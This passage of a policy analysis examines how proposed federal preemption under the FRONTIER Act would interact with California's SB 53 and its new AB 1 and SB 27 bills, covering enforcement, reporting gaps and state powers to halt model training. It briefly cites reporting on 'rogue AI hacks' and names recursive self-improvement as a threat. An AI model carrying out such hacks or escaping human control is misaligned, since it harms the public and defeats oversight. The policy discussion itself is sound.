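Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI would therefore probably survive either proposal, because it relies on laws that apply to every business. But a penalty case for failing to file a state incident report would depend on how Congress treated violations from before the federal law took effect.

The FRONTIER Act could also leave a gap in reporting. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to open a federal reporting channel, and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027 and preemption began at once, developers might have no working channel for incident reports until 28 August and no duty to have a framework until March 2028. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

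#### The role left to state attorneys general

State attorneys general could no longer enforce their own states' frontier AI laws but could help enforce the federal one. Under the U.S. House text, an attorney general who opted in would receive the incident reports that developers send to the Under Secretary, and could sue for penalties and injunctions. Attorneys general from all fifty states could opt in, including those whose states have passed no frontier law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta would gain some powers he lacks under SB 53, including daily penalties and a right to ask for a review when a developer redacts too much from a published safety assessment.

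Federal officials would have priority, however. A state would have to notify the US Attorney General before suing, where feasible. If the US Attorney General sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations while that case continued. If a state sued first, a later federal case would put the state's case on hold.

Suppose California seeks $60 million from a developer that withheld a report for 60 days. The US Attorney General then files a case over the same report and settles it for $1 million in a binding judgment. California's case could resume only if the federal case had ended without a binding resolution on the merits, so the settlement would probably end California's case. An administration could use this rule to protect a developer.

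States would opt in under regulations written by the Under Secretary. The bill sets no deadline for these regulations, though it sets a 180-day deadline for several other sets of rules. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, states might lose their own laws and be unable to enforce the federal one. Adding a sentence to the bill that allows attorneys general to opt in by letter would remove the problem.

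### One national rule, or several?

Supporters of preemption point out that a frontier model is a national product. A developer can't train one version for Illinois and another for New York, so in practice the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. The dangers also cross state lines, and federal agencies have technical staff and classified intelligence that a state emergency office lacks. Obernolte presented the June draft as a clear federal framework that would protect Americans while promoting innovation. Trahan's office argued that frontier standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level".

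Opponents reply that Congress should set a minimum and let states go further, as it does in much of environmental and employment law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum into a maximum. He argued that states had protected people from new technology for two decades while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states.

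The cost of complying with several laws is a weak argument for preemption at present, because the three state laws share most of their text and all have a mechanism for accepting federal incident reports in place of state ones. The stronger argument is that a future state law could in effect set national policy. For example, if California limited how much computing power a company could use for research, voters in the other 49 states would have no say in it.

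Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an experiment that can supply real-world evidence for federal policy, which is also a reason for Congress to wait before displacing it. If Congress had displaced it in 2026, the experiment would have ended before California published its first count of incidents.

The strength of the federal replacement matters most. The FRONTIER Act has wider reporting duties than any state law and much larger penalties, so the public might benefit from replacing state laws with it if federal officials enforced it. If they did not, states would have few ways to fill the gap, and they could not pass stricter rules on the same subjects until a later Congress acted.

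### The next Congress and California's new bills

As of September 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives had recorded no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond referring it to two committees. Its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027.

According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, and AI is expected to top the agenda. Democratic control makes a bill that only overrides state laws less likely. But President Trump could veto a Democratic bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Since the president wants a single national standard, the most plausible bargain would combine preemption with stronger federal duties, roughly as Obernolte and Trahan have already proposed.

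On 7 December, the first day of their new session, California's legislators introduced two bills that go well beyond SB 53 (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. One such threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The state would assign evaluators to oversee large developers, and the bill would strengthen whistleblower protection. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, a power that no state now has under its frontier law.

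Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make developers report each month how they divide computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers. The emergency office could limit the share for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls these limits "speed limits".

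Bonta is a sponsor of both bills, which in California means an outside backer who helps promote a bill. He told Newsweek that the ASSURE Act was "vitally needed", which suggests that he does not think SB 53, the law he enforces, is enough. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, takes a similar view. He thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

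The two bills would greatly expand the work of the emergency office. Newsom's last budget proposed two positions there to implement SB 53. Deciding how much computing power a laboratory may safely use for research is far harder than reviewing a short incident report. If legislators passed the bills without funding specialists, officials could not use their new powers with confidence.

Timing is another difficulty. The legislature normally can't act on a bill until 30 days after its introduction. By then Xavier Becerra will be governor, and he has not committed to Newsom's proposals. A bill he signed in autumn 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, but Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, believes full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. Making the bills effective immediately would require a two-thirds vote in each house.

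Federal preemption could override both bills. Newsweek notes that the June draft could conflict with California's plans for testing and controlling development. The FRONTIER Act would probably block the state-assigned evaluators, since independent verification is one of its listed subjects. Its effect on shutdown orders and computing limits is less clear because neither is on the list. Developers would still argue that such orders obstruct the federal emergency powers in the same bill. To settle the question, Congress would have to specify in the text who can stop a frontier model.
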